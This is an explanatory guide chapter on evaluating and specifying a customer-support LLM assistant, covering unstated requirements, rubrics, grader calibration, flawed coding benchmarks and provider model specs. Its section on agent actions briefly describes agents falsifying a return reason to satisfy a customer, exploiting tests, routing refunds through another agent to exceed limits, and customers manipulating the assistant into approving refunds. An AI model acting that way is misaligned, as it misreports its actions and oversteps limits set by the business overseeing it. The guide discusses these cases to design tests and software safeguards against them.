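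The ML component here consists of the model, the prompt and the code around them, such as the code that looks up a customer's order. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as a function of its code, data, data transformations, model, prompt and computing environment. A test result therefore applies only to the combination tested, and the test report should identify the prompt version as well as the model.

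Evaluators test many of the same properties in language models as in other models, and the practitioners Lewis and colleagues surveyed thought that most properties mattered for both. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Repeating a test on the same input is therefore informative, which it isn't for most classifiers. Evaluators still need a varied test set, because asking 200 questions five times each doesn't produce 1,000 independent cases.

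### The prompt as requirement and implementation

A tester of ordinary software can compare the code with a separate specification. In a prompt, the sentence "Tell customers who pays for return postage" both states a requirement and instructs the model to meet it. Suppose a developer deletes the sentence to save space, because the model mentions postage anyway. The shop still needs the model to tell customers who pays, but the only written record of that requirement is gone, and an evaluator who derives the tests from the prompt will not check it.

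Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested whether language models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They wrote 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and they rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and missing from others. They then used scripts and language models to check the outputs against all 20.

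On average, the models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, however, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was higher for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), than for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about bad weather (22.9%). It was 65.2% for requirements that came from developers' existing prompts. Real prompts seem to contain many requirements that the model would meet anyway, so an evaluator who relies on these prompts may test mostly the easy ones.

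Unstated requirements were also less stable. Their success rates varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. When the researchers swapped a model for another version from the same family, the success rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

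Stating every requirement in the prompt does not solve the problem, because models then meet a smaller share of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt, but when one prompt contained 19, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 averaged 79.7%. If failures are independent, an 85% average means that at most about 5% of outputs (0.85¹⁹) meet all 19 requirements.

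Yang and colleagues therefore tried a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt. It raised the average by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements that the model already met. Because the prompt no longer states those requirements, compliance with them is more likely to drop when the model changes. The researchers recommend testing the full list after every change, so the list has to be kept somewhere other than the prompt.

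The exact rates are probably out of date, since newer models can follow more instructions at once. GPT-4o extracted or proposed the candidate requirements, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three people considered important, so a real business might not insist on all of them. But whether a model meets an unstated requirement depends on default behaviour that the provider can change.

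### Criteria that change during grading

Because of the criteria drift described earlier, developers often cannot write the full list in advance. The drift also complicates automatic grading. In 2024, *Who Validates the Validators?* introduced EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible graders for each, either as Python code or as prompts for a language model. A person grades a sample of outputs, and the tool keeps the graders that agree best with that person, whose standards may still be changing.

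Suppose the shop's staff grade 100 replies. They pass 55 of the first 60, then notice that some replies about refunds give no date for the payment, and start to require one. They pass 33 of the remaining 40. The overall pass rate of 88% mixes two standards. When staff regrade the first 60, 9 of the passes fail because they lack a required date, and the rate drops to 79%. Staff should therefore record which version of the criteria they used for each grade, and regrade old outputs after a revision.

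Yang and colleagues later suggested that a requirement may itself be ambiguous if an automatic grader gives inconsistent results or disagrees with people. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark, discussed below, for which the person who wrote each set of criteria also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separated them. This should expose some vague criteria before anyone grades a model, though the solutions may share that person's blind spots.

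### Running the requirements as tests

In evaluation-led development, the team stores its requirements as test cases, scoring rules and thresholds, and runs them on every change. Alenezi writes such a specification as S = (D_eval, {m_j}, {τ_j}). D_eval is the set of test cases, each m_j is a measure, such as the share of wrong answers, and τ_j is its threshold. The set of acceptable configurations is

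A(S) = { c : m_j(B(c), D_eval) ≤ τ_j for every j }

where B(c) is the behaviour of configuration c and ≤ stands for "at least as good as". A validation gate is a check that accepts or rejects each new configuration. It is statistically sound at level δ if it accepts one from outside A(S) with a probability of at most δ.

The definition applies the thresholds to the test cases, but the thresholds should apply to all the chats that the test cases represent, with a margin for chance, as in the previous section.

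Alenezi also requires the configuration to stay acceptable over time, even though the specification may change. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the expected answer for a customer who bought something 20 days ago changes from yes to no. The team has to update the test cases along with the prompt, or the gate will reject an assistant that answers correctly. The provider can also change the model without telling the shop, so the team should run the tests on a schedule as well as after the shop's own changes.

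### A rubric for a customer-support assistant

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an output. Lu and colleagues divide theirs into blockers, which an output must meet to score anything, and weighted criteria, which add to the score. The table applies this division to the shop's assistant, with invented figures. The shop receives 1,000 chats a day, 400 of them about returns.

| Criterion | Grader | Kind | Limit on failures | Reason for the limit |
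|---|---|---|---|---|
| States nothing false about returns | Language model that has the policy text | Blocker | 1% of chats about returns | The shop honours wrong promises, which cost about €30 each, and accepts a loss of €120 a day |
| Passes the chat to a person if the customer asks for one or reports an injury | Program that compares the log with staff's labels | Blocker | 1% of such chats | Other customers may own the same dangerous product |
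| Answers the question | Language model | Weight 3 | 10% of chats | Customers without an answer send an email, and staff can handle 100 a day |
| Does not pass on other chats | Same program as for the second criterion | Weight 2 | 15% of other chats | Staff can take 200 chats a day, and about 50 really need them |
| Uses at most 120 words | Program that counts words | Weight 1 | 20% of chats | Most customers read on a phone |

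In one test case, a customer who bought a lamp 20 days ago has changed their mind and asks whether they can return it. They can, but they have to pay the postage. A reply that promises free postage fails a blocker and scores zero. A correct reply of 150 words scores 5 out of 6.

A useless reply that only refers the customer to the returns page scores 3 out of 6 and passes both blockers, so the shop should make answering the question a blocker too. Lu and colleagues look for such gaps by having the rubric's writer imitate a lazy programmer who wants a passing score. They also have the writer produce an unusual but valid solution, to check that the rubric accepts it. Here, if the customer hasn't said whether the lamp is faulty, that solution could be a reply that asks first, because the shop pays the postage for faulty goods. The criterion for answering the question should therefore allow necessary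 questions.

The weighted score helps the developers compare two prompts, but the shop should release the assistant only if it meets each limit separately. Otherwise, short and friendly replies could offset false promises in the score. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of chats about returns contain a false statement, the evaluator could test 1,000 of them and allow at most 4 failures.

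### Checking the model that grades

The result then depends on the language model that looks for false statements. *Who Validates the Validators?* warns that such graders inherit the problems of the models they evaluate. Yang and colleagues compared their grader's judgements with human ones and found 95.6% agreement on average, but such a figure can mislead when failures are rare.

Suppose the assistant makes a false statement in 20 of 1,000 test chats. The grader catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 980 good chats, so it agrees with people in 97.6% of cases. A grader that passed every chat would agree in 98%. The team therefore needs to know both what share of bad chats the grader catches (80% here) and what share of good chats it wrongly flags (about 2%).

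With these two rates, the team can correct the grader's count. If q is the share of chats it flags, s the share of bad chats it catches and f the share of good chats it flags, the estimated share of bad chats is

(q − f) / (s − f) = (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 2%

which is over the limit of 1%. Without the correction, even a perfect assistant would fail, because the grader would flag about 2% of its chats.

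People can easily read the 36 flagged chats, but the 4 the grader missed are hard to find among the other 964. A random sample of 100 would include any of them only about a third of the time. The team can measure s with less work by giving the grader 100 replies in which staff have planted errors, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Yang and colleagues also note that a grader may favour models from its own family, so the shop might use a grader from another provider. If that provider updates the grader, its scores can change even when the assistant has not. The team should then repeat the check before comparing new scores with old ones.

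### Tests that reject correct solutions

A grader that runs ordinary code can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard benchmark for coding models, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code. It succeeds if its change passes the project's tests, which it does not see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% required specific implementation details, and those for 18.8% checked functionality that the description did not mention. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never uses, so a correct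 solution with any other name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, but that still means about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement. Some models passed flawed tests because the solutions were in their training data. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used memorized release notes from a project to supply a parameter name that the tests required but the description did not mention.

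OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks among the 731, and human reviewers found 249. They differed most on tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the human reviewers identified in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so more tasks may be broken. For the shop, this suggests that a language model can help check a rubric but should not be the only reviewer.

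Tests can also pass work that doesn't meet the needs of the people who use it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback.

### Would the maintainer accept the change?

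The coding company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around that question. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The prompts are deliberately short, so an agent has to infer some requirements from the project.

In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and an ordinary print command for the remaining lines. The printed text was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer treated this as a blocker.

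Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a stricter version, released in October, with 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers conditions an agent should be able to infer from its instructions and the existing code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a similar place, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. These figures are averages of weighted scores in which any change that fails a blocker gets zero, so they do not measure the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

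Both FrontierCode and the flawed benchmarks penalise models for missing something that was not in the prompt. They differ in whether a competent person could have worked it out. Nobody could infer the name get_annotation, but an experienced programmer would probably look for the second bug. Lu and colleagues checked this by having researchers solve a random subset of the tasks. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

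The shop can apply the same standard by asking whether a new employee with the same policy text and order record would have known what to do. If not, the shop should add the requirement to the prompt before treating the mistake as a model failure.

### What an agent may do on the way

An assistant that can issue refunds is an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as producing text. An agent can reach a good result by a bad method. For instance, the assistant might record the lamp as faulty so that the customer gets free postage. A test that checks only the outcome will pass this, because the customer is satisfied and the return goes through. *Introducing FrontierCode* includes limits on method, such as which files and how many lines an agent may change. Agents may also exploit the test itself, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking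 such shortcuts by hiding a project's history and cutting off network access.

For the shop, requirements on actions could look like this:

| Requirement | What enforces it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can read only the logged-in customer's orders | Database permissions | Ask for another customer's order |
| It can refund at most €50 per order and €1,000 a day | Payment software | Attempt one refund of €60, then two of €30 on the same order |
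| It announces a refund only after the payment goes through | Program that compares the reply with the log | Make the payment software fail during a chat |
| It records the true reason for a return | Prompt, and staff who read a sample of logs | Chats in which a false reason would benefit the customer |

The requirements in the first two rows should not depend on the model's behaviour. If the evaluator tested 3,000 chats and found no leak of another customer's details, the true rate could still be almost 0.1%, or about one leak a day. A database that refuses requests for other customers' details prevents those leaks whatever the model does, much as the thermal fuse protects the toaster. The payment limit caps the loss at €1,000 a day, even if a customer finds a message that gets the assistant to approve every refund.

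The limit also has to cover indirect refunds. An assistant that has reached €50 might ask a colleague or another agent to refund the rest, so the payment software should count every refund the assistant requests, whoever carries it out. The requirement in the last row is harder to enforce because no program can check whether the lamp is faulty, so the shop has to rely on the prompt and on people who read the logs.

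### The provider's rules and the shop's

The assistant's behaviour also depends on what its provider trained the model to do. OpenAI publishes its aims in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers such as the shop direct the model within them, and users give instructions subject to both. OpenAI described most of the guidelines in an earlier version as defaults that developers and users could override.

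The Model Spec belongs with the shop's environment assumptions. It gives a reason to expect a truthful assistant, but a general commitment to honesty does not limit false statements about returns to 1%. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The shop therefore still has to write and test its own requirements.

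A revision can also affect requirements that the shop never wrote down. The new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style so that style can adapt to what people prefer. A shop that liked the old default style should write down what it wants and add it to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can now explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects. The change may make little practical difference. Still, the assistant's users are customers, who may have no interest in protecting the shop, so the shop has another reason to enforce the refund limit in software.

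### Detailed rules or the model's judgement

The shop could write a rule for every situation it can think of, or describe its aims and leave the rest to the model. Detailed rules are easier to test, and staff can see which one the assistant broke. But Yang and colleagues found that models follow each rule less reliably when there are many. Rules can also be wrong in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the prompt tells the assistant to refuse all returns after 30 days, and a customer writes on day 45 that a lamp gave them an electric shock. An assistant that follows the rule literally will refuse the return and may leave a dangerous product in use.

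OpenAI wants its models to use judgement in such cases, within limits. The Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns both that purely literal obedience fails in cases people did not anticipate and against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. GPT should raise considerations the person may have missed and leave the decision to them. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a further reason for limits. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

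Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character than the Model Spec does, and Mowshowitz thinks the new version of the Spec has widened the difference. He also criticises many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious for a model to learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A test set has the same weakness if every chat in it has an obvious answer.

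The evidence for relying on a model's judgement is mixed. Models often meet common expectations without instructions, and this should improve as they become more capable. But they did worst on conditional requirements in Yang and colleagues' study, and even the best model in Cognition's October results earned less than half of the available score on tasks that require this kind of inference. A model cannot infer a fact it hasn't been given, such as that the shop's staff can take only 200 chats a day.

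It therefore seems best to write rules for business-specific facts and expensive mistakes, and to enforce those rules in software where possible. Matters such as tone can be left to the model, as long as the tests still cover them. The prompt could also include an instruction to pass a chat to a person when following a rule seems likely to cause harm.

The shop can test the assistant's judgement by collecting chats that its rules do not settle and having several experienced employees decide separately which responses would be acceptable. Where they agree, the assistant should give one of those responses. If half would refund a customer who is two days late and half would refuse, the shop has no requirement for that case yet, and its manager has to set one before the evaluator can mark either answer wrong.
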